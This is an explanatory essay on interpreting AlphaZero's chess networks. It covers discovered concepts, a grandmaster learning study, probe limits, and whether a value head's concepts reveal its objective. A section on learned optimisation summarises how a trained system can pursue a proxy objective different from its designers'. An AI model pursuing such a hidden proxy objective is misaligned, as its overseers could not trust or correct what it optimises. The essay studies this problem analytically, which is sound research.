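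The higher rank of activations from AlphaZero's games than from human games is weak evidence that the network holds concepts humans lack. AlphaZero's network produced both sets of activations, so the comparison is between two collections of positions and includes no human representations. A grandmaster may understand a kind of position that seldom comes up in grandmaster games. A higher rank also doesn't mean that each extra direction represents an idea. Rank only counts directions, so the comparison can't show whether human games fill some that AlphaZero's games don't.

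The value head shows almost no difference in rank. At layer 20 both sets reach the maximum of 64, so rank could not reveal a difference there even if one existed, and at layer 21 the gap is two. The researchers therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23. A concept from layer 19 is available to the value head, but layer 23 belongs only to the policy head.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

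In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White chose 9.Be3, a natural developing move for the bishop. AlphaZero prefers 9.Bg5. If Black replies 9…h6, attacking the bishop, it retreats to e3. White then has the same position as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That looks like a free move for Black. Schut and colleagues explain its drawback with the following line:

9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 0-0 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4

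On move 11 the players exchange knights, and White's queen then captures a pawn on d4. Black's knight jumps to g4, exposing White's queen to the bishop behind it. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. White has won a pawn but given up a queen (9 points) for a knight and a bishop (6 points).

After the sacrifice, White continues to develop pieces and has no checkmate or immediate win of material, which is why the researchers call the sacrifice strategic. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position. If White plays 9.Be3 at once, while the pawn is still on h7, the same sacrifice loses.

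The sacrifice occurs in a side line, however. In the main line of AlphaZero's search, Black exchanges knights on move 9, the queens stay on the board, and White is slightly better. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 clever for more ordinary reasons. Once Black's pawn is on h6, Black's plan of pushing the f-pawn works less well, and White can attack the h-pawn by advancing on the kingside. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness with a bishop move is an old idea, but they think combining it with the queen sacrifice may be new.

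In another, quite different-looking puzzle for the same concept, White plays the quiet move 21.Qd2, which prepares to push the b-pawn in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the shared concept as using tactical weaknesses to improve one's pieces and restrain the opponent's. They concede that the connection between the examples may not be immediately clear.

Schut and colleagues also drew a graph of links between concepts, based on how well the presence of one predicts the presence of another. The graph links this concept to the human concepts of space and recapture. But it contains 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept narrows down the meaning only a little.

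### The test with four grandmasters

In the preprint, the researchers thank their four participants by name (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) but report the individual results anonymously. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games for the probing paper, so at least one of the four knew its style.

The grandmasters worked at home. They spent two hours solving puzzles, then one hour studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then two hours solving new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the hour of study and normally four after it. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed wrong reasoning.

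| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 puzzle |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which fits 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal version lists only 15 puzzles in that phase, which makes the score 47%. The player gained one puzzle on either count.

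Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because even the least variable set of whole-number gains that fits these counts gives about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice 0.32, but the actual gains could vary more than this minimum.

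The grandmasters probably did improve, but it is harder to tell whether they learned the concepts, because the study had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers in between, and nobody studied one concept and then faced puzzles for another. The student networks did have a comparison of this kind.

Without it, several other explanations remain. The later puzzles were different from the earlier ones, and although the researchers divided them at random, a dozen per player is few enough that the later set could easily have been less difficult. The player who began with no correct answers also couldn't have done worse. And after an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might simply have learned that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. The researchers raise this last possibility and reply that top players already look for moves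 that are not obvious, which is reasonable but doesn't rule it out.

Treating AlphaZero's move as the correct answer is also a problem. The researchers checked by self-play that AlphaZero's evaluations of the puzzle positions were sound and removed positions where its evaluation changed abruptly, but they did not remove positions where another move was about as good. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved its rook to d1 while the grandmaster considered e1, and Schut and colleagues admit that many moves would have worked. In another, AlphaZero forced a draw at once, and the grandmaster objected that a person would play on without risk, hoping for a mistake.

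A higher score can therefore mean better chess, or only closer agreement with AlphaZero's choice of moves. Scores could also be too low, because in the final phase players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a failure. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right. They published the puzzles, so others could run a controlled version with more players.

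### New ideas or new weights on old ones

If the grandmasters did learn something, it could be an idea new to chess players or a better sense of how much familiar ideas count. In the handcrafted evaluation, which is a weighted sum of features, a new idea would add a feature, while a better sense of familiar ideas would change the weights. Suppose White is a pawn down (material −1) but has an advantage of 2 in space. A player who gives material a weight of 1 and space a weight of 0.2 gets −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and prefers Black. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.5 gives −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, which favours White, without adding a feature.

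Much of what the researchers observed fits this description. They think AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and more to space and active pieces. In one puzzle AlphaZero, a pawn down, advances the pawns around its own king instead of trying to win the pawn back. The researchers suggest that human players learn rules of thumb early, such as bringing the king to safety, and that these rules bias which concepts the players consider in a position.

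The grandmasters' comments give this view mixed support. They called some ideas "something new" and "not natural". But one of them judged a quiet pawn move that AlphaZero preferred to a bishop sacrifice "technically strong but again within [the] human perspective".

The distinction is also not sharp. AlphaZero sacrifices its queen only in some positions. If the right weight for material depends on the arrangement of the pieces, the network has to detect that arrangement. A detector for "positions where space outweighs a pawn" assigns every position a number, so it counts as a concept in the sense that probing studies use, even though a coach could explain each ingredient. By that standard, AlphaZero very likely has concepts without human names. The claim that it has concepts people could not build from the ones they know is much stronger. One could test it by trying to rebuild the discovered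 vectors from the vectors for human concepts. The novelty filter uses directions from human games instead, so it does not test this claim.

Schut and colleagues argue that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words express ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They may be right, but their argument makes the stronger claim hard to refute, because a familiar-sounding explanation could not count against it.

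Recent work suggests that ordinary language can capture at least part of what sets engine moves apart. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored explanations of chess moves by whether the motifs they describe carry over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly when asked directly, often making superficial remarks about the board. Having the models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other nearly tripled the average score. This method resembles Schut and colleagues' contrast between chosen and rejected lines, but it produces a phrase instead of a vector. The result doesn't show that every engine idea can be expressed in such a phrase.

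### What researchers cannot read in the later layers

A different kind of support for this view comes from the parts of the network that nobody has managed to interpret, chiefly the later-block patterns that McGrath and colleagues extracted without labels. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates a square's 256 activations at a given block as

z(square) ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

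where the f's are 36 patterns shared by all squares and positions, and the ω's measure how strongly each pattern is present on that square. Neither may be negative, so patterns can add up but never cancel. The researchers fitted the patterns on 10,000 positions, separately for each of the 20 blocks, which gave 720 patterns in all.

In the readable patterns, computation builds up over several blocks. One pattern in the first block marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, and related patterns in later blocks extend to longer moves. Another pattern seems to mark good moves for the side to play, such as capturing an undefended queen.

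McGrath and colleagues connect the unexplained patterns with the levelling-off of their probe scores. They conclude that their list of concepts mainly covers the earlier layers and that the later layers need new methods.

Not all of this should be read as superhuman knowledge. McGrath and colleagues point out that 36 may be the wrong number of patterns. The activations at a square may also no longer concern that square, and then a map of where on the board a pattern is strong would be meaningless. Or a pattern may be too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier patterns that feed into it. The later blocks also have to prepare the choice of a move, and that computation might look strange even if the chess behind it were ordinary.

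In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a bolder conclusion from a different network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 layers for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Probe accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers, but by layer 15 it had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

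The researchers also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the best method fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers report a drop of 10–20%, but their full results show falls of 1.5 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. They infer that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

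This is weak evidence about AlphaZero because the model learned to imitate an engine and never played against itself. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions from online human games. Its later layers also don't produce superhuman chess. Lomasov and colleagues give its rating as 2750, which the best human players match, and it plays closer to amateur level on Chess960.

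The fading may have a simpler explanation, which is that the probes are partly reading the move itself. The model receives the candidate move as part of its input, and two of the three probes read only the activations at the move's place in the sequence. Someone who knows that the move is a pawn push on the a-file can guess that the theme is "advancement of the a-, b- and c-pawns" without understanding strategy. Early layers hold the move nearly as it was entered, while later layers turn it into an output and may drop details that are no longer needed. The probe that reads the whole sequence avoids this problem, but it scored only 57–67% on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues also report no control with an untrained network.

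A network can also use its deep layers to imitate human chess. Maia-3 is a transformer trained to imitate human players, including their mistakes. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the model's computation shifts towards deeper layers as the skill level it imitates rises. The paper compares this with the finding that people plan further ahead as they become better players.

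## The view that encoded concepts do not reveal the objective

A third view is that even a complete list of the concepts in a value network, including ones people had not yet named, would not show what the network estimates or the objective of an engine built around it.

A network that predicts chess results well will encode whatever helps to predict them, including material. A network that only reports who has more material must encode material too. Finding material inside a network is therefore little evidence about whether it predicts results or counts material. Suppose an investigator considers both equally likely beforehand, and expects a probe for material to succeed on 99% of networks that predict results and 100% of networks that count material. A successful probe then moves the odds that the network predicts results rather than counts material from 1:1 to 0.99:1.

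### Two evaluators that mostly agree

Let W be an evaluator that always favours the side that is winning, and M one that always favours the side with more material. With invented numbers, their verdicts on 1,000 positions might look like this:

| | M favours White | M favours Black |
|---|---|---|
| W favours White | 450 | 50 |
| W favours Black | 50 | 450 |

The side with more material is winning in 900 of the 1,000 positions. In the other 100 it is losing, perhaps because its opponent gave up a piece for an attack on the king.

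Someone who saw only W's output could name the side with more material 90% of the time, which scores 0.8 on the scale where guessing scores 0. Someone who saw only M's output could name the winning side equally often. Probes for material in W and for winning in M would therefore do well even if neither evaluator computed anything beyond its own output.

An investigator can distinguish the evaluators only on the 100 disputed positions. A random sample of ten positions would miss all of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and only a sample of at least 29 would bring that risk below 5%. Choosing positions deliberately is much quicker. If the evaluator favours the side with less material, it isn't M, and finding out which side has less material only requires counting the pieces.

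Confirming that the objective is W is harder, because the investigator has to know who is really winning. It is harder still if the alternative is closer to W than M is. Suppose the alternative also includes king safety and agrees with W on 980 positions. Only 20 positions are left to tell the two apart, and they are probably the ones that people find hardest to judge. If the evaluator is stronger than any human, a surprising evaluation of one of these positions could mean that the evaluator has a different objective or that the investigator has misjudged the position.

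### Means and ends in a chess plan

In their work on concept discovery, Schut and colleagues distinguish between the terminal and instrumental goals of a chess plan. The terminal goal is the best possible result, which is the same in every position. The instrumental goals depend on the position, and include capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board. They assume that similar situations produce similar instrumental goals, and therefore similar concepts. Because their method is designed to find these means, additional concept vectors would mostly represent more means, which makes them poor evidence of the network's objective.

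An instrumental concept should stop mattering once the result no longer depends on it. Suppose White can give checkmate on the next move, and the investigator adds a black rook in a corner where it cannot interfere. White's material balance falls by five points, but an ideal estimate of the result stays at 1 because White still wins.

The weight of material drops to zero when the result is settled. This is more telling than variation in the weight from position to position, which would not be enough by itself because many weights in Stockfish's handcrafted formula also varied.

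### Predictions, goals and attitudes

An investigator who knows that the value head estimates the game's result still does not know what the engine pursues, because the search determines how that estimate affects the choice of move. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018), posted on GitHub, includes a line that adds a move's average value to its search score. If a programmer reversed that line so that low values raised the score, the engine would steer towards defeat, though clumsily, since its estimates assume that both sides will play to win. The network itself would be unchanged, so every probe would score exactly as it did before.

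In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. A concept, such as "rook", is a component of a proposition, such as "White is a rook up". A system can take different attitudes to the same proposition: it can represent it as true, give it a probability, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to understand a system, because we also need to know the propositions and the system's attitudes to them. He uses "attitude" in a broad sense that does not require a mind. A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Both are temperatures, but 70 degrees is the goal because of how the thermostat uses it to control the heating.

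Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. His short chess example lists the goal of winning the game, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A value head could supply the 0.8. In Go, where KataGo distinguishes only wins and losses, a win probability of 0.8 corresponds to a value output v of 0.6, because (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The goal of winning is a separate entry, and in AlphaZero it depends on how the search uses v.

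Probes are badly suited to identifying an engine's objective. To train a probe for material, a researcher labels each position by counting the pieces. To train one for "the engine is pursuing material", the researcher would already have to know in which positions the engine was doing so, which is what the probe was meant to detect. Chalmers makes the same point more generally, arguing that probing works for belief-like attitudes but that it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

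Changing a network's activations can provide evidence that it uses a concept without revealing its objective. Chalmers describes a network that learned the board game Othello. Researchers altered its internal record of a square from a black piece to a white one, and the network then made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used its record of the board, and so had something like a belief about it. But the same experiment could succeed on a network that played to lose, because that network would also need a record of where the pieces were.

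### How training can favour a proxy

Training does not necessarily rule out M, even though the value head learns from results and not from material. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why a learned system can end up with a different objective from the one its designers used. The paper focuses mainly on networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on some internal objective, called the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training uses to select the network. Training scores the network's outputs, so it cannot distinguish two internal objectives that lead to the same outputs on the training data.

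In one example, a system learns to find the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward until someone paints the doors blue. In another, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A system that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, so the training data distinguish the two objectives, but the system's behaviour does not.

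Pursuing a proxy may even have an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to evolution, which made people care directly about food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pursuing material would similarly reduce the computation needed by a chess system limited to one pass through a network, since material is much easier to compute than the result of the game.

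AlphaZero differs from these examples in a way that should make pure proxies less likely. Programmers wrote its search, and training scores the value head on the estimate itself. In the example of the two evaluators, the best a network could do from material alone is to output 0.8 when White is ahead and −0.8 when Black is. Its average squared error over the 1,000 positions would be

(900 × 0.2² + 100 × 1.8²) / 1,000 = 0.36

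compared with 0 for a network that always predicted the result. Training would keep pushing it to deal with the 100 exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this kind of design, a learned predictor combined with a hard-coded search, and agree that it avoids some of the problem. A bad prediction counts against the network even when it would have led to a good move. They add that the training data still leave open what the predictor will output in situations unlike those it trained on. For a chess network, that means material could still mislead it in types of position that self-play rarely produces. Whether AlphaZero-style networks also search internally, as a mesa-optimiser would, is a separate matter.

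### Recovering a reward from behaviour or from values

The mathematics of reward learning describes more exactly what is hidden. A reward is a number that a system receives at each step, and the system tries to maximise the total. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer the reward from behaviour. A central difficulty, which they call degeneracy, is that many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because then no choice is better than any other.

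Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of evidence leave open, assuming unlimited data. One way to disguise a reward, long known to leave optimal behaviour unchanged, is potential shaping. Without discounting for delay, it replaces a reward R with

R′ = R + Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

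where Φ can be any function of the position that is zero once the game is over. In chess, let R be the result, paid at the end, and let Φ be 0.1 for every point of material by which White leads. Suppose White wins a queen on move 20, keeps the nine-point lead and gives checkmate on move 40.

| | Paid on move 20 | Paid on move 40 | Total | Value between the two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
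| With shaping | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The shaped reward adds points when White captures material and subtracts them at the end of the game. In every game that starts with level material, the total equals the result. White therefore has no reason to play differently than it would if rewarded only for the result, and if White plays perfectly, nobody could tell from its moves which reward it was given.

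Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers the value of every position by exactly that position's potential, Φ. After White wins the queen, for example, the reward still to come is 1 without shaping and 0.1 with it. A value network can therefore contain information about the objective that cannot be inferred from the engine's moves.

Under stricter assumptions, values identify the reward completely. If the reward depends only on the position, and the investigator knows how the system chooses its moves, then

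reward(s) = V(s) − average V of the next position

again without discounting. Suppose White chooses equally often between a move that leads to a value of 0.8 and one that leads to 0.4. The average is 0.6. If the current position also has a value of 0.6, then it pays nothing. If its value is 0.9, it pays 0.3.

A real network's values contain errors, and this calculation cannot distinguish an error from a reward. An output of 0.65 instead of 0.6 might mean that the position gives a reward of 0.05, or that the network is slightly wrong. The errors are also unlikely to be random. For example, a network that overrates extra pawns would appear to receive a small reward for them.

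If the reward can also depend on what happens next, two rewards can be indistinguishable until conditions change. Suppose Black answers a certain move with reply A or reply B equally often. A reward of 0.5 after either reply gives White's move the same value as a reward of 1 after A and 0 after B. Against a new opponent who always plays B, the move is worth 0.5 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new conditions differ from the old.

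Changing a system's conditions on purpose can also help reveal its objective. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if a system deliberately keeps some randomness in its choices, an observer can recover its reward, up to a constant, by seeing it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates. This suggests testing an engine against varied opponents or under altered rules, though a network trained for one set of rules may play badly under another.

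### Why finished games do not settle it

Chess seems ideal for applying the formula that recovers rewards from values. With exact values seen from White's side, every unfinished position has the average value of the positions that follow it, so its reward is zero. A finished game has no next position, so its value equals its reward, which is 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. If the network's values were exact, an investigator could find the objective just by showing it some finished games.

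AlphaZero's design spoils this test. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, explains that AlphaZero's search stopped at finished games and took their value from the rules instead of the network. In the pseudocode that erenon posted, training also leaves out finished positions. A game of 80 moves, counting each side's moves separately, supplies 80 training positions, from the starting position to the one before the last move. The pseudocode is simplified, and as written its search would use the network to evaluate even a checkmate, so the MuZero paper is the better guide to how the search worked.

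Leela's training files had the same gap in 2018. On the project's forum, a user asked about turning the files back into games (anomander, 2018, *File format training data?*). A developer replied that one could find each move by comparing a position with the next. Another user wrote a program to do this but could not recover the last move, evidently because the files did not contain the position after it. Every stored position did include the result of its game.

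A value head trained this way might output nearly −1 for a player who has been checkmated, because the position resembles positions it learned from. But nothing in training requires this, and a strange output would not show that the network has a strange objective. The program's rules score finished games, so an investigator who received only the network would not have the part of the program that defines winning.

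Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, and its search can continue past the end of a game. DeepMind therefore trained it to keep predicting the same value there. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), which examined the program on games including Gomoku (five in a row), found that its values remained accurate as long as the search did not go too far past the end. Reading the objective from finished games therefore makes more sense for MuZero than for AlphaZero. For AlphaZero, it would be better to use positions one move before the end, which training did include, although resignations made them less common.

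### What is known about the target, and what concepts rule out

AlphaZero's value head has a known training target. Together with the network's strength, this makes it very unlikely that the value head merely counts material. This is a good reply if the question is about AlphaZero, but it does not help concept-based methods, because the evidence comes from the training procedure. An investigator who found the same network without its training history would not have that evidence.

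Encoded concepts can also help rule out some candidate objectives, even if they cannot identify a single one. The useful concepts are those that only one candidate needs. For example, opposite-coloured bishops affect the result but not the material count. If a probe for them succeeded on 60% of networks that predict results and 5% of networks that count material, finding the concept would multiply the odds in favour of predicting results by 12. McGrath and colleagues' successful probes for pins and mate threats are similar evidence against a pure material counter.

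This works less well when the candidates are close. Consider a network that estimates the average result, with a draw halfway between a win and a loss, and another that estimates only the chance of a win. Both need material, king safety, opposite-coloured bishops and nearly everything else on a chess player's list. They can still disagree about which position is better:

| Position | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average result | Chance of a win |
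|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Risky | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

An engine that maximised the average result would choose the safe position, and one that maximised wins would choose the risky one. Both could encode the same concepts, so an investigator would have to look at how each network combines them.

### Observations that would separate the candidates

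Several tests need only the value head's output on well-chosen positions. The table compares ideal versions of three candidates, all from White's side: an estimate of the result, a count of the material now on the board, and an estimate of how much material White will gain.

| Observation | Result | Material now | Future material gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White has soundly sacrificed a rook and will force checkmate without capturing anything | Favours White | Favours Black | About zero |
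| White captures a queen that Black could not save | Hardly changes | Rises by 9 | Falls by 9 |
| White can mate next move, and Black receives an extra rook that cannot interfere | Stays at 1 | Falls by 5 | Stays at zero |
| Two positions have the same pieces, but White wins one and the other is a draw | Differs | Is the same | May differ |

Real networks would follow these patterns only roughly, so an investigator would need many examples of each.

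To learn the whole engine's objective, one has to watch the moves it makes with the search running. A position where it can either give checkmate or take a free queen may reveal little. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* notes that AlphaZero's reward is the same for a win now as for a win fifty moves later. An engine whose only objective is winning might therefore take the queen first. The choice is informative if taking the queen would forfeit the win.

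An investigator can also change the activations that represent material and check whether the value estimate still moves when the result is already settled, or train similar networks on different objectives and compare them. To show that a value head tracks winning rather than a close substitute, the investigator needs positions whose true result is known independently of any engine's judgement. Endgame tablebases provide these when few pieces remain, and fortresses are especially useful because the side with more material cannot win.

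## How much of the value estimate human concepts explain

Linear probes predict a human score, such as Stockfish's total, from a network's activations. To measure how much of AlphaZero's value estimate human concepts explain, one must instead predict the value head's output from those concepts.

A probe's accuracy for a concept can differ greatly from the share of the network's output that the concept explains. For example, a network might output 0.3m + 0.4u, where m is material, u is a quantity that no person has described, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads m perfectly scores an r² of 1, yet material explains only 0.09 of the output's variance of 0.25, or 36%. Conversely, if a network only counts material, one human concept explains all of its output, but probes for king safety may well fail.

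### A formula from concepts to value

McGrath and colleagues approximated the value head's output v with

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are concept values for a position, the w's are weights and b is a constant. They chose tanh because AlphaZero's own value head ends in it. For each checkpoint, they fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games by minimising the average absolute gap between v̂ and v.

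For the broader concepts they used six of Stockfish 8's terms and divided each by its standard deviation, so that a weight gives the effect of a typical difference. Here is one position with invented values and weights, from the viewpoint of the side to move:

| Concept | Value (standard deviations) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| King safety | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
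| Mobility | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Threats | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Space | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Imbalance | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.45. Adding b = 0.05 gives 0.50, and tanh(0.50) is 0.46. If a draw counts as half a point, the expected score is (1 + 0.46)/2 = 0.73, so the side to move should score about 73 points in 100 games despite its material deficit. Calculating the chance of a win also requires the chance of a draw, d, which Leela's network outputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the chance of a win as (v + 1 − d)/2, where v is the value estimate, here 0.46. With d = 0.3, the side to move wins 58% of the time and loses 12%.

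Because of tanh, the same advantage changes the output less when the game is nearly decided. One more standard deviation of material adds 0.6 to the sum. In this position, that would raise the output from 0.46 to 0.80, but if the sum were 2, the output would rise only from 0.96 to 0.99.

### Piece values

McGrath and colleagues first tried the formula with only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They used only positions where at least one of these counts differed. When all the counts are level, the formula gives the same output for every position, so it cannot explain any variation among those positions.

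After 128,000 training steps, the weights divided by the pawn's weight approach the piece values that beginners learn. These ratios don't show how much material matters overall. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 for a pawn, knight and queen give the same ratios as 0.3, 0.9 and 2.7, although material counts three times as much in the second set.

Researchers can get similar piece values without looking at the value head. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, fitted the same kind of formula to the results of 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero played against itself. Any network that predicts such results well should give roughly the same ratios between piece values, however it computes its predictions. The ratios are therefore good evidence that AlphaZero's value head learned what pieces are worth in play, but little evidence of how it computes its estimates.

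Piece values also depend on how one measures them. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) defined a piece's value as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when the piece is removed. They took the median for each piece type over positions from grandmaster games.

| Method | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Fit to AlphaZero's results (Tomašev and colleagues) | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
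| Removal from the board (Tang and colleagues) | 1 | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Tang and colleagues suspect that rooks and queens get low values because Stockfish now ties its scores to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A side that has lost a knight is already likely to lose the game, so losing a queen instead can't reduce its chances in proportion to the queen's greater value. The tanh formula has the same property. With weights of 0.3 for a pawn and 2.7 for a queen, removing a pawn from a level position changes the output by 0.29, and removing a queen changes it by 0.99. The queen therefore appears to be worth only 3.4 pawns, although its weight is nine times the pawn's. McGrath and colleagues avoided this distortion by comparing the weights inside tanh.

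Their choice of error measure may also have helped a little in producing weights that agree with conventional piece values. They minimised absolute errors because they found that using squared errors systematically underestimated the piece weights. Calling a weight an underestimate requires some idea of the right answer, so the agreement with convention may be slightly less independent than it looks. However, Tomašev and colleagues used squared errors and still obtained fairly conventional ratios.

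### What the weights of broader concepts can tell us

Before training, none of the six Stockfish terms has a weight that differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space become significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps and grow substantially from about 32,000 steps, when probes also begin to find many concepts in the activations. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon falls back to about zero.

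These results come from the 2022 journal article. In the 2021 preprint, material starts to count at 16,000 steps, while space starts to count late and its weight stays fairly low. Different definitions may explain some of this difference, since a weight can be detectable long before it is large. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely much on the exact order.

More seriously, we don't know how well the formula fits. McGrath and colleagues set aside 30,000 positions to test it, but neither the article's main text nor the preprint's appendices report how close v̂ came to v on them. We can't infer the fit from the weights, because the same weights could come with an r² of 0.9 or 0.3.

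The weights also don't reliably rank the concepts by importance, because the concepts overlap. A side with more space usually has greater mobility too. If space and mobility have a correlation of 0.9, a formula with weights of 0.4 and 0 makes nearly the same predictions as one with weights of 0.2 and 0.2. The difference between their predictions has only 5% of the variance of the first formula's predictions. A slightly different sample of positions could therefore shift much of the weight from one concept to the other.

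The result for imbalance is ambiguous in the same way. It is consistent with the failure of probes to find imbalance in the last block, but Stockfish calculates imbalance from the piece counts, which also largely determine material, so the material term may already include most of the information imbalance could add. A better test would fit the formula with and without each concept and compare the errors on new positions. It would also fit each concept alone, because when two concepts overlap, removing either one can have little effect on the error if the other remains.

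Weights per standard deviation are also averages over the sample. If king safety decided a few games outright but hardly mattered in most, its average weight would be modest. The six terms leave out passed pawns, so the formula can miss the main feature of an endgame in which one side is about to promote a pawn.

A sum also misses interactions between the concepts. An exposed king is a serious problem when the opponent has a queen and often a minor one when the queens are gone. If it lowers the value by 0.5 in the first case and by nothing in the second, and both are equally common, the best single weight lowers the estimate by 0.25 in both cases and is off by 0.25 each time. Some of Stockfish's terms do contain interactions, since king safety depends on which enemy pieces are near the king, but summing the terms adds no further interactions except through the levelling-off due to tanh.

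Tang and colleagues' results indicate roughly how much a single piece's value depends on context. Their best simple model, which used only a piece's type, colour and square, missed the piece's removal value by an average of 78 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A model that also received a summary of the whole board missed by 65. In one pair of positions, this second model valued a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns when White's pawns blocked its diagonal and at 950 when it was supporting an attack, while the simple model valued it at 539 in both.

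Removing one piece at a time also has a problem with interactions between pieces. If a queen and rook attack together, White's chance of winning might be 0.9 with both, 0.6 with either alone and 0.5 with neither. Removing either piece lowers the chance by 0.3, which would suggest that the pair contributes 0.6, but removing both lowers it by only 0.4. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) averages a piece's contribution over different sets of other pieces. In this example, the queen and rook would get 0.2 each, which adds up to the correct 0.4. Because these contributions always add up to the engine's full evaluation, they can divide it among the pieces but cannot measure how much of it remains unexplained.

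### Where the probe and Stockfish disagree most

McGrath and colleagues examined the errors of a probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations. For the probe at the tenth block of the fully trained network, they looked at the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's predicted score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

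Counting material is typically misleading halfway through an exchange. If Black's queen has just taken White's and White can take back, the count puts White nine points behind, although material will be level after the recapture. Stockfish left such captures to its search, but AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and then depends on the network's estimate alone. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself must do some lookahead.

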